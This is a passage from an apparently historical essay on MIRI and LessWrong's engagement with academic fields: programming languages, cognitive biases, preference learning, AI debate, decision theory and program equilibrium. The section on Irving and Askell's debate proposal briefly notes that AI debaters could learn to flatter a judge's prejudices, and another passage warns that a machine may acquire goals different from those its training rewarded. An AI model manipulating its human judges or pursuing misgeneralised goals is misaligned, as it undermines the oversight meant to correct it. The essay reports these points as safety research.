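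The best-known recruit was Edward Kmett, who maintains a large share of the libraries that other Haskell programmers rely on. When MIRI (2018) announced his arrival, it also appealed for more functional programmers, whose skills it thought were particularly well suited to its new research. Jaan Tallinn, a long-time donor, initially funded Kmett's position. But Kmett was pursuing his own project, a language and tools for writing very complex programs with known desirable properties. MIRI said this project was independent of its new research directions and not part of its core research.

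Kmett later wrote in a LessWrong comment that he worked "around the edges", removing obstacles to MIRI's research and occasionally helping with its private projects. He said some of what he wanted to do would not work in private because he needed a lot of outside feedback. Kmett, MIRI's most prominent programming-language specialist, therefore did much of his work in public, although colleagues used his field's tools privately on the core projects.

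The new directions did not last. MIRI's spending on all its activities grew from just under $2.1 million in 2017 to slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", and that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved to different experiments. His assessment did not cover agent foundations, which MIRI had continued alongside the new projects.

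### What the missing papers would settle

MIRI consulted good programming-language specialists before it settled its agenda, but they had little visible effect on which problems it chose. It later used their tools for work that few of them could see. This private work may have started earlier than the announcements suggest, since Soares traces its predecessor to ideas that Fallenstein began to develop around 2015, when she was also working publicly with Kumar and Gross.

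Without the papers, outsiders cannot tell whether MIRI's new foundations rediscovered or extended what specialists in types or synthesis already knew. They also cannot judge how much Haskell and type theory contributed to the ideas, since a team can write code in Haskell without using recent research on programming languages. For the same reason, the failure is not evidence against the field's methods, and none of the three causes Soares considered is specific to them.

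Soares reported in 2018 that, while working on the new directions, he had stumbled on a solution to the original problem in MIRI's earlier logic work, how machines can approve their successors. He promised a paper soon, "or, at least, eventually", and MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) still called it forthcoming. Logicians cannot check the solution until they have a copy, as Weaver had of the 2013 draft on the same problem, which he corrected within months.

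## Cognitive science and the study of human values

Cognitive science studies the people whose wishes a machine should serve, unlike the logic and programming-language research that MIRI used to describe how a machine reasons. Safety researchers used cognitive science in two ways. Yudkowsky and other LessWrong writers read it mainly to correct their own thinking about the future. From 2015, researchers at Oxford and Stanford used it to study how a machine could learn what people want, given that people often act against their own wishes.

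### Correcting the researchers' own judgment

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), written for a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited, is a guide to the errors people are likely to make when they estimate the risk of human extinction. Like naturalist philosophers, Yudkowsky thought that advice on reasoning should start from experiments on how people reason. He drew mostly on the heuristics and biases programme, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman started in the 1970s. A heuristic is a mental short cut that usually gives a good enough answer, and a bias is the predictable error that comes with it.

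| Bias | An experiment Yudkowsky cites | What he concluded about global risks |
|---|---|---|
| Availability: judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind | People thought accidents killed as many people as disease, which kills about 16 times as many | Nobody has seen humanity go extinct, so people probably underestimate the risk |
| Hindsight: thinking afterwards that an event was easy to foresee | 24% of people found a city negligent for not guarding against a flood; among those who knew that the flood had happened, 57% did | People underestimate what it costs to prevent a disaster, because they forget all the other warnings that looked just as serious |
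| Conjunction fallacy: rating a detailed story as likelier than part of it | 89% of 88 students thought Linda, a former student activist, more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller | Details make a forecast more convincing but less probable |
| Anchoring: staying too close to a starting number | After a wheel of fortune stopped at a low number, people's median guess for the African share of UN members was 25%; after it stopped at 65, it was 45% | Experts who give a best guess first will put too narrow a range around it |
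| Scope neglect: ignoring the size of a problem | People would pay $80 on average to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000 | A tenfold rise in possible deaths does not make people ten times as determined to prevent them |

Yudkowsky credited his sources and reported their experiments carefully, with only small slips, such as giving the wheel's low number as 15 when it was 10 in Tversky and Kahneman's paper. He also considered other explanations, such as that the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. To rule this out, he described an experiment with a die that had four green faces and two red ones. Students chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it appeared within 20 rolls. Of 125 students, 65 percent preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to the same sequence without the first green, although the shorter sequence appears whenever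 the longer one does.

Yudkowsky treated the conjunction fallacy as more settled than it was, writing that it had "survived all experimental tests meant to disprove it". People do make the error, but how often depends on how the question is worded. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer had argued since the early 1990s that many such errors shrink when the question is about numbers of people instead of probabilities. Yudkowsky used the same method to explain the right answer, asking readers to imagine 1,000 women and count the bank tellers.

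He took less from evolutionary psychology, which explains habits of mind by the conditions in which human ancestors lived. He wrote that the ancestral environment had no moving pictures, so people could trust whatever they saw. He thought this helped explain why journalists discuss the *Terminator* films almost as if they were a historical precedent for AI. He coined the term "generalization from fictional evidence" for this and described it as a mixture of anchoring and availability, which he credited to earlier research. He cited no experiment on whether films change anyone's forecasts about AI.

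Safety researchers used another idea from evolutionary psychology for longer. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that animals carry out the behaviours that evolution gave them and do not pursue reproduction as a goal. For example, people enjoy sex but use contraception. On LessWrong, this became a standard way to warn that a machine may acquire goals quite different from the one its training rewarded.

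Yudkowsky also applied the research on biases to himself. People who like a technology tend to rate its benefits high and its risks low, even when the two are unrelated. He recalled that he had once expected AI to bring the greatest benefits of all, and that it had given him "not the least anxiety". He also warned that learning a list of biases can make people reason worse, because they may use it only against arguments they dislike. He was borrowing existing findings, and he told his readers to consult the original papers.

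### Findings that did not last

In the early 2010s, psychologists began repeating well-known experiments and often failed to get the same results. According to LessWrong's own wiki, early posts on the site cited some of the findings that failed to replicate, such as those on priming.

Psychologists use "priming" for two kinds of effect. People recognise the word "nurse" slightly faster after reading "doctor", and this result is solid. Social priming, in which a slight cue supposedly changes how people behave, is doubtful. John Bargh reported, for example, that people walked more slowly after working with words about old age. According to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), psychologists had published 12 studies of this effect by 2012. When one study did not reproduce Bargh's result, the researchers claimed to have discovered a condition on which the effect depended. Together, the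 studies were compatible with anything from a slight effect in the opposite direction to a very large effect in the predicted one. Kahneman asked for stronger evidence in 2012, but Bargh never delivered it, and later independent studies mostly found no such effect.

*Reversals in psychology* (2020), a list of results that have not held up, finds no good evidence for many forms of social priming. It also cautions that a failed replication usually weakens the case for a claim without proving the opposite.

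Yudkowsky's chapter cites Brian Wansink's finding that shoppers buy more tins of soup when a sign limits them to 12 each. In 2018 Wansink announced his resignation from Cornell University after an inquiry there found academic misconduct in his research. The misconduct is a reason to trust the soup study less, though it doesn't show that the study was wrong. The central experiments of Tversky and Kahneman have held up much better. Nobody seems to have checked all the studies that Yudkowsky cited on LessWrong, so the share that failed is unknown.

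Writers close to LessWrong took psychology's replication problem seriously. In 2015 a project at the University of Virginia repeated 100 psychology experiments, and more than 60 percent failed to replicate. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argued in the *New York Times* that this was a normal part of science. The Slate Star Codex post *If You Can’t Make Predictions, You’re Still In A Crisis* (2015) disagreed. Many LessWrong members read the blog.

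The failures do little harm to MIRI's argument about AI, which does not rely on priming, but they weaken some of the advice on how to think. Yudkowsky reasoned that if a random number can shift people's guesses, a whole film must shift them much more. Priming researchers drew similar conclusions about everyday behaviour from small laboratory effects, and many of those conclusions turned out to be wrong.

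### Inferring values from biased choices

Biases also matter to a machine that has to learn what people want by watching them, a method computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning. Cognitive scientists developed a close relative, inverse planning, to explain how people read one another's intentions. The machine must assume something about how choices relate to wishes, and the simplest assumption is that people choose what is best for them apart from random slips. But many human errors are not random. A smoker who wants to quit may smoke every day, and a machine that attributes choices to either wishes or random slips would infer that she wants to smoke.

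Suppose a woman drives home past a snack bar. A snack there is worth 6 to her, and dinner at home, two steps further on, is worth 10. She can have only one, because the snack would spoil her dinner. Like many people, she discounts rewards that she has to wait for:

*value = reward / (1 + delay)*

| Where she is | Snack | Dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps before the snack bar | 6 / 6 = 1 | 10 / 8 = 1.25 |
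| Two steps before it | 6 / 3 = 2 | 10 / 5 = 2 |
| At the snack bar | 6 / 1 = 6 | 10 / 3 = 3.3 |

A person sets out intending to eat at home, but wavers two steps from a bar and stops for a snack. Psychologists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting.

A machine watches her at the snack bar on 100 evenings. It assumes that she does not discount and that her only errors are occasional slips. In a common formula for such slips, the odds of choosing one option over another are *e* raised to the difference between their values. At the bar, the snack seems worth about 2.7 more to her than dinner, so she buys it on about 94 evenings. If she directly compared the snack's value of 6 with dinner's value of 10, she would buy it on about 2. The machine therefore infers that a snack is worth 2.7 more to her than dinner, when it is really worth 4 less. Watching another 100 evenings would make it more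 confident in this error. If it then took over her shopping, it would buy snacks instead of the dinners she values more.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that can avoid this mistake. Open Philanthropy counted three projects on learning preferences from behaviour among the Future of Life Institute's grants, and this Oxford and Stanford study was part of one of them.

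The program starts with a large set of imaginary people. They differ in what they like, what they believe, how strongly they discount the future and how often they slip. Some are "naive" and expect to keep to their plans. Others are "sophisticated" and foresee that they will give in to temptation, a distinction the team took from economics. For each imaginary person, the program calculates how likely that person would be to take the path it has observed. It then applies Bayes' rule:

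*P(person | path) ∝ P(path | person) × P(person)*

The program raises the probability of each hypothetical person who would probably have taken that path and lowers the probability of the rest. It can therefore estimate preferences, beliefs and biases together. The team wrote it in WebPPL, a language that Goodman and Stuhlmüller had designed for this kind of calculation.

The researchers tested their program on a simple map with a vegetarian café and two doughnut shops. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she would have gone to the other shop, which was nearer. The program infers that she either acts very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café slightly more than the doughnuts, because with a stronger preference she would have walked on. Beth takes a longer route to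 the café that avoids the tempting shop, as a sophisticated person would. But if a noodle shop on her route is closed, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed, and the program also allows for that explanation.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the same behaviour:

- In the first experiment, 120 people had already seen the character choose the café twice. They rated several explanations, and gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice's route and avoiding it for Beth's.
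- In the second, 31 people explained one route and 40 the other in their own words, without any such history. People and program agreed on the three likeliest explanations. Temptation came below false beliefs and simple preferences.
- In the third, 50 people saw a character eat doughnuts twice and go to the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the café, and 54 percent of the people thought so too. A version of the program without time inconsistency favoured the doughnuts.

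The third result is weaker than it looks because the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the true figure could be slightly under half. But even a 50-50 split would be evidence against the rule that people must want most whatever they choose most often. A more serious limitation is that nobody knew the right answer, because the characters were invented and the program could only match other people's guesses about them. The researchers acknowledged this and called for a better standard and tests in more realistic settings.

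The study extends work from psychology, economics and computer science, and cites all three. It also shows how much a program has to assume. At the snack bar, a woman who does not discount and values dinner at only 3.3 would behave exactly like the one in the example. The program can distinguish the two only if it also has data on their earlier behaviour and its list of possible biases includes hyperbolic discounting. If a bias is missing from the list, the program has to attribute the behaviour to something else.

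*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) gives conditions under which an observer can work out someone's preferences exactly, even if that person does not decide optimally. It covers single yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to treat a patient. A doctor who treats a patient who is 99 percent likely to be ill and sends home one who is 1 percent likely to be ill reveals little about how she weighs a missed illness against a needless treatment. Her decisions about doubtful cases reveal much more. The paper proves that greater uncertainty can make preferences easier to identify, but the result does not cover sequences of choices, such as those made on a drive home.

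### The call for social scientists

Evans and colleagues wanted machines to learn by watching people. Machines can also learn by asking people questions, but the answers are biased too. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell of OpenAI addressed this problem in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They argued that most safety researchers had trained in machine learning and did not know how to run careful experiments on people. They did not claim the idea was new, and listed the work on hyperbolic discounting among its precursors.

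Irving and Askell's main example was a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a person decides which was more truthful and useful. The systems learn to win, and the hope is that honest arguments win most easily, because a judge can follow and check reasoning that she could not have produced herself. But if she prefers arguments that confirm her prejudices, the systems will learn to make them. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would work with judges above some level of ability and make matters worse with judges below it, but nobody knew whether most people were above that level.

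The AI systems of 2019 could not hold such debates, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play both debaters and the judge. They had tried this informally. In one game, two players saw a picture of a cat or a dog and the judge did not. One player told the truth and the other lied, and at the end each could reveal a single pixel to the judge. The honest player usually won. However, the judge could always catch the liar by asking both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, since people find it hard to lie that fast. A machine might not find it hard, so the honest player's success against human liars is weak evidence about debates between machines.

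Irving and Askell also tried a debate about theoretical computer science. The judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest debater never noticed. In the next debate they let the judge ask questions. These trials were too informal to prove anything, but they gave Irving and Askell a good reason to want experimental psychologists involved. They hoped to learn whether some people are reliably better judges, whether training helps, and whether people who judge well on one subject also judge well on others. Their model was research on forecasting, which had found amateurs who consistently outperformed many professionals.

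Irving and Askell announced on OpenAI's website that the company was hiring full-time social scientists and that they were meeting regularly with a behavioural science centre at Stanford. Few jobs followed, and by 2022 the field had perhaps two openings a year at most. These suited only quantitative researchers who could program and had run large experiments.

Language models can now argue fluently, so people no longer need to stand in for the debaters, but the questions about judges remain. AI companies also came to depend on human judgment to train language models. People compare answers, and the models learn to produce the kind that people prefer. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Studying People to Study AI* that this treats the person as a training signal and not as the subject of research.

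### Embodied cognition

Inverse planning treats thought as information processing, in which the body matters little. Researchers in embodied cognition reject that view and hold that people think with their bodies, so that perception, emotion and physical skill are parts of intelligence. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example that a thing looks "climbable" only to a creature that could climb it. The paper criticizes mainstream AI for still treating perception as independent of the body.

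The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell used the view that intelligence depends on the body to challenge the case for AI risk. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, lists "Intelligence is all in the brain" among four common fallacies, and says nearly all AI research has assumed that intelligence does not need a body. Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had imagined enormously intelligent machines that pursue a badly chosen goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Mitchell objects that nobody has shown that intelligence can exist apart from the emotions, culture and common sense that shape human goals. If it can't, a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would also understand why it should not carry out an order with disastrous results.

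*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) answers that this objection contains no direct argument that intelligence and goals must go together. It adds that a machine with perfect common sense and human biases would be dangerous in its own way. People often understand an order and disobey it. Years earlier, LessWrong members debating embodied cognition had made the related point that aircraft fly without flapping their wings, so a fact about how humans think need not apply to every possible mind.

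Since Mitchell wrote, language models without bodies have learned to write software and prove difficult theorems. That is strong evidence against the claim that a machine needs a body to be intelligent. Defenders of the claim can reply that the models learned from text by people who had bodies, and so acquired the results of physical experience secondhand. But defenders who argue this concede that a machine can become very capable without a body of its own, which is what matters for safety.

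The embodied view is more persuasive about human values. Hunger, pain and tiredness influence what people want and how well they resist temptation. In the snack bar example, a single formula represents all of that. A machine that knew the driver had not eaten since breakfast could better predict her choice, and might also better judge whether to respect it. An essay on the EA Forum similarly argued that safety researchers pay too much attention to the brain's values and too little to the body's. *Embodied cognition is a hot topic in cognitive science*, a later post, noted that the essay had received only one comment, which was three words long.

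One unanswered essay is weak evidence of neglect, and arguments on LessWrong show that some members knew about embodied cognition and rejected it. The critics also have not made the idea easy to use. A 2022 workshop report, *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence*, asks how cognitive science could help with aligning AI to human values, a notion it calls "ill-defined". Evans and colleagues turned a theory of human error into a method that others could test, but the embodied school had no comparable program.

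### Barriers to studying people

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them to find out why so few run studies with human participants. Researchers in every discipline wanted more of this work than they were doing. They rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle (2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4), followed by lack of funding (2.3) and lack of participants (1.8). They rated worries about their careers much lower (0.9).

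Studies of people cost far more than computational research. One interviewee lost a grant and had to abandon a fully planned study of how people interact with AI, budgeted at about $300,000. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. The second interviewee's colleague, who was running large experiments on people, wanted to go back to building benchmarks because he could finish one in a few months.

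Training also matters. On the same scale, technical researchers rated uncertainty about methods 1.9 on average, compared with 0.9 among researchers who study AI's social effects. The technical researchers also collaborated less with other disciplines. Both groups rated studies with people as more useful than studies without them for addressing four specific risks, but the technical researchers did so by a smaller margin. Respondents in general favoured human studies less for future risks, the kind that early safety research was about.

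Several interviewees described pressure from senior colleagues. A doctoral student had given up persuading an adviser who cared only about benchmarks, and was fitting social questions into what still looked like an ordinary AI thesis. A woman in a theoretical group avoided studies with human participants because she feared her colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research. Outside universities, many organisations have no ethics board to approve experiments on people. One non-profit works around this by paying for students to run the experiments at universities.

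The sample limits how far these results generalize. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together. About 71 percent of respondents were academics, and the people who agreed to an interview probably already liked human studies. The team therefore thinks the real divide is wider than the one it measured. That is plausible, but the team's members all do such studies themselves, and a survey of the large AI companies could produce different results.

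More studies with people would not automatically produce better evidence. Some interviewees thought existing experiments were badly designed, and Bo and colleagues warn against "human-washing", in which researchers add a few participants to make a study look sound. Researchers in human-computer interaction have spent years working out how to make laboratory tasks realistic, but safety researchers who test how much AI improves people's performance rarely use this work. A technical researcher in the study suspected prejudice among people in AI safety, some of whom believe that little of the good research has come from traditional academia.

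## Philosophy, decision theory and game theory

Many LessWrong members also expected little from academic philosophy. Yudkowsky thought philosophers admired problems instead of solving them. In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, who became MIRI's director later that year, told the forum's members that they had more in common with philosophers than they realised.

### The dispute over Quine

Muehlhauser argued in *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy* that the site was "largely a philosophy blog". He wrote that its main positions had been standard for half a century in a movement that followed W. V. Quine, a Harvard philosopher who regarded philosophy as continuous with science.

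As evidence, Muehlhauser listed views that Quine and Yudkowsky shared. Both trusted observation over pure reasoning, and both rejected libertarian free will, the idea that people can make choices that nothing causes. Both tried to show that traditional philosophical questions were confused, or to restate them in an answerable form. Their views were closest on knowledge. Quine wanted philosophers to study how people actually get from the evidence of their senses to a picture of the world, which is a question for psychology. This seems circular, because it uses science to justify science. Muehlhauser found the same reply to this objection in both writers, that people can only examine their minds with the minds they have.

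Yudkowsky had written that he knew of no central collection of this kind of philosophy. Muehlhauser replied that hundreds of philosophers produced it. He admitted that they were a minority, and that most philosophers still tested definitions against intuition, as Socrates did. For example, when someone defines justice as returning what one owes, Socrates objects that nobody should return a weapon to a man who has gone mad.

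In the comments, Yudkowsky accepted much of the overlap but called it unimportant. He had rejected libertarian free will at about fourteen, as soon as he thought about it. He was interested in which brain processes make people feel that they have it, and he knew of no follower of Quine who had worked that out. Muehlhauser replied by listing about 20 useful contributions from philosophy, including reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and particular judgments until they fit together. Yudkowsky had used this method in his proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at.

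Yudkowsky assigned several of the best examples of useful philosophy to other fields. He counted Alfred Tarski as a mathematician and Judea Pearl as an AI researcher, and he credited Nick Bostrom's work to the transhumanist movement. Another member complained that he was labelling whatever he disliked as philosophy. The objection was fair, because philosophy can't look useful if its successes are always credited to other fields.

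Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser ended on better terms, agreeing that philosophy can be useful and that using philosophers' vocabulary sometimes helps. Yudkowsky still denied that LessWrong was a branch of mainstream philosophy, and Muehlhauser did not want to argue about the label. Yudkowsky wrote that some ideas are "cheaper to reinvent than to look up and then modify". He said he had invented his positions on ethics "on the fly" and then searched Google for their nearest philosophical equivalents, and Muehlhauser took his word for it.

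If Yudkowsky's account is right, he mostly rediscovered these ideas, though he may have absorbed some of them indirectly. He had read about one of Daniel Dennett's main ideas before he formed his own theories of AI, and Dennett had studied under Quine. One commenter also pointed out that people pick up philosophical ideas from the general culture without knowing their source.

Another member defended isolation, writing that people who work apart from a field make mistakes and reinvent things but also find new ideas, and that early contact with the field can reduce all three. Game theory is a good test of this claim because its results are theorems with known publication dates.

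### Programs that read each other

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the first player's listed first:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two fully rational players should still cooperate, because each knows that the other will reason the same way. The game theorist J. V. Howard later compared the players to two good students who are given the same arithmetic problem and must reach the same answer. Most game theorists were not persuaded, because a player who expects the other to cooperate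 can still gain by defecting.

The problem changes if each player submits a computer program that can read the other's code before choosing. Preston McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Tennenholtz (2004) named the subject in *Program equilibrium*. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Two copies of the code-matching program meet this condition because each player earns 2, and a player who submitted anything else would face a defector and get at most 1.

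According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025), Tennenholtz also proved the much more general result that programs can achieve any feasible payoffs in a game, as long as each player gets more than the other could limit them to. It is unclear whether he knew of McAfee's and Howard's work, so academics may have rediscovered the basic idea too.

Programs that compare text are fragile. If one player adds a comment to the code, the program works as before, but the two versions now defect against each other.

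LessWrong members had come up with the same idea and called it "quining cooperation", after a programming term for code that reproduces itself. In 2012 one of them announced in *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as "program equilibrium"* that he had found Tennenholtz's paper and two later ones by accident. He thought he had been looking for work on decisions with limited computing time. He and, at his request, Patrick LaVictoire had already searched the literature, but neither knew the right keywords. The discovery gave him "a mini-crisis of faith, and a new appreciation of academia".

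This is one of the clearest cases on the forums of members rediscovering an existing idea and renaming it. They had looked for earlier work, so a dismissive attitude doesn't explain why they missed it. One commenter thought that people learn the keywords for such searches mainly by spending time with a research group, which self-taught researchers rarely do.

### Cooperation by proof

By then the forum also had a better program, which the 2012 post called "Loebian cooperation" and presented as apparently new. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues developed it at MIRI's April 2013 workshop and named it FairBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). FairBot looks for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise.

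A proof can show what an opponent's program will do without running it. If both programs instead simulated each other, the first would have to simulate the second simulating the first, and so on without end.

Suppose two FairBots meet. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates, B the statement that the second cooperates, and □ mean "the axioms prove".

1. The first program cooperates if it finds a proof of B, so □B implies A. In the same way, □A implies B.
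2. So if the axioms prove both A and B, both statements are true.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part. So □(A and B) implies "A and B".
4. The axioms are strong enough to prove everything up to this point. By Löb's theorem, they therefore also prove "A and B".
5. Each program finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem, which stopped MIRI's machines from trusting their successors, makes cooperation possible here. This is surprising because it seems equally consistent for both programs to find no proof of cooperation and defect. The outcome depends on what the programs do when they find a proof. If they instead defected on finding a proof of defection and otherwise cooperated, the same argument would make both defect.

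As long as its axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it. It can also cooperate with programs written in other languages, and even with some that use different axioms.

One weakness of FairBot is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues wanted to avoid this, and pointed out that people do not repay a cold virus for failing to make them sicker. Their second program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

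The second proof needs slightly stronger axioms. FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because there is no proof that such a program will cooperate. To prove that FairBot defects, PrudentBot has to assume that arithmetic is consistent, which Gödel's theorem shows the ordinary axioms can't prove.

No program is best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs it can prove would cooperate with a program that always defects, and so punishes the caution that makes PrudentBot successful. They connect this problem to earlier academic results by Luca Anderlini and David Canning. They also say their theorems do not yet show that intelligent agents would cooperate in real life, where nobody exchanges source code with perfect reliability and the proofs might take too long to find.

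The 2014 paper extends earlier work. It cites Rapoport, McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz and credits them with the matching program, and it credits the central proof about FairBot to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. It adds cooperation between programs with different code, PrudentBot, and a general theory of programs that act on proofs about each other. Its mathematical tools came from provability logic, an established branch of logic.

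Academics took up this work. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extended the argument to programs that can search only proofs of limited length, and a version appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), published in *Theory and Decision*, offered a simpler alternative. His program cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's action. Each simulation has a chance of stopping, so the chain of simulations almost certainly ends. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that these different kinds of program can cooperate with each other.

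*Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium*, presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2023, cites the 2014 paper alongside McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz as part of a single literature. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the FairBot proof in an appendix. Conitzer and Oesterheld, of Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a research agenda on the game theory of advanced AI in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*.

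Program equilibrium is still cruder in practice than in theory. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament in which many of the programs simply searched for text meaning "I will cooperate with you". He thought such tricks could be better than nothing for a program that can't do much computation.

The forum member who defended isolation was partly right about this case. LessWrong's members repeated work that was up to 28 years old, but they found the proof-based version before they discovered the academic papers. Nobody can know whether they would have found it if they had read Tennenholtz first. Reading him later let them say precisely what they had added.

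### Acting as if one had promised

Barasz and colleagues also took inspiration from alternatives to the two standard philosophical theories of rational choice. Under causal decision theory, people should choose the act that will cause the best results. Under evidential decision theory, they should choose the act they would be happiest to learn they had chosen. In 2009 Wei Dai proposed an alternative on LessWrong that became known as updateless decision theory. An updateless agent chooses a complete rule for responding to whatever it may observe, and judges the rule by the probabilities it held before observing anything.

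*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presented a closely related theory to philosophers. The theory treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that may be computed in more than one place. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world will give the same answer to 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, someone who predicts a person accurately must have something like a copy of that person's decision procedure. The person should therefore ask which output of the procedure would be best, given that the prediction would change with it.

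Their clearest example is a problem by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a woman dying in the desert and offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. The woman values her life at $1 million. Should she pay once she is safely in the city?

| Theory | What she asks in the city | Does she pay? |
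|---|---|---|
| Causal | Which act will cause the best results from here? | No |
| Evidential | Which act would be better news, given that I am already safe? | No |
| Functional | Which output of my decision procedure would be best, given that the driver predicted it? | Yes |
| Updateless | Which rule would have been best before I knew whether the driver would take me? | Yes |
| Gauthier's constrained maximisation | Is this a fair and beneficial agreement with someone who also keeps agreements? | Yes |
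| McClennen's resolute choice | What did the plan I adopted require? | Yes |

A woman who will pay loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100, and in the other the driver misjudges her and leaves her to die. Her average loss is $10,990. A woman who will not pay is left to die 99 times out of 100, for an average loss of $990,000. But a woman of either kind who reaches the city is $1,000 richer if she keeps the money.

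The last two theories in the table are older than LessWrong. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that it is rational to become someone who keeps beneficial agreements with others who do the same. If people can usually recognise such a person, she will receive offers that a pure opportunist never gets. Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that a rational person can adopt a plan and carry it out, even if she would prefer to abandon it when considering only what lay ahead. Both philosophers would tell the woman to pay, for reasons similar to Yudkowsky and Soares's.

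The newer theories go further because they require no agreement or plan. In one example, a person faces two transparent boxes, one holding $1,000 and the other $1 million. A reliable predictor filled the second box only because she expected the person to leave the first. The person has promised nothing and may never have heard of the predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares still advise leaving the $1,000, because people who would take it almost always find the second box empty. They say their agents act as they would have committed to act, without having to commit in advance.

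Updateless and functional decision theory are therefore best classed as extensions of this older work, with some rediscovery. Yudkowsky and Soares name several philosophers with similar ideas, including Wolfgang Spohn, Christopher Meacham and Gauthier, but they cite only a 1994 article of Gauthier's. They list McClennen only as an editor of a volume containing someone else's paper. They don't cite Howard either, although his example of two students given the same sum makes much the same point as their example of two calculators. Yudkowsky knew Howard's example, since the 2014 paper he co-wrote quotes it.

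### How philosophers received the theory

Yudkowsky and Soares submitted their paper to a philosophy journal, and one of its referees, Wolfgang Schwarz, later published his report. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz writes that he recommended major revisions. The paper had already been through one round of review, and the editors rejected it. He denies that they did so because the writers were outsiders. Leading philosophy journals accept fewer than 5 percent of submissions, and he thought this paper was not clear or accurate enough. He also complained that it did not discuss *Morals by Agreement* or Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory", both of which it closely resembled.

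His deeper objection was that the theory requires people to suppose that a mathematical truth is false, because the function has only one output for a given input and they must imagine it giving another. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a false mathematical statement. If the function had recommended taking both boxes, the second box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares had admitted that they lacked a satisfactory account of such reasoning and called this the theory's main drawback. They considered the difficulty technical, and noted that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures that may turn out to be false.

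Schwarz also doubted that people who followed functional decision theory would do better. In one of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. His father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory had recommended against having children, the son would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. The theory therefore recommends that he have children, while a follower of causal decision theory stays childless and happy.

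Schwarz suggested another way to get the benefits that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted. A causal decision theorist who is proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer will refuse to pay, and blackmailers will learn to leave such people alone. An engineer could therefore change what an agent cares about without changing its decision theory. This would not help with the transparent boxes, but Schwarz thought such cases almost never arise.

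One reader replied that several of Wolfgang Schwarz's examples were impossible, because a perfect predictor would never blackmail someone who was sure to refuse. Schwarz answered that his predictors were reliable but fallible. A longer response on LessWrong, *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"*, went through his claims one by one and called some unfair and others plainly wrong.

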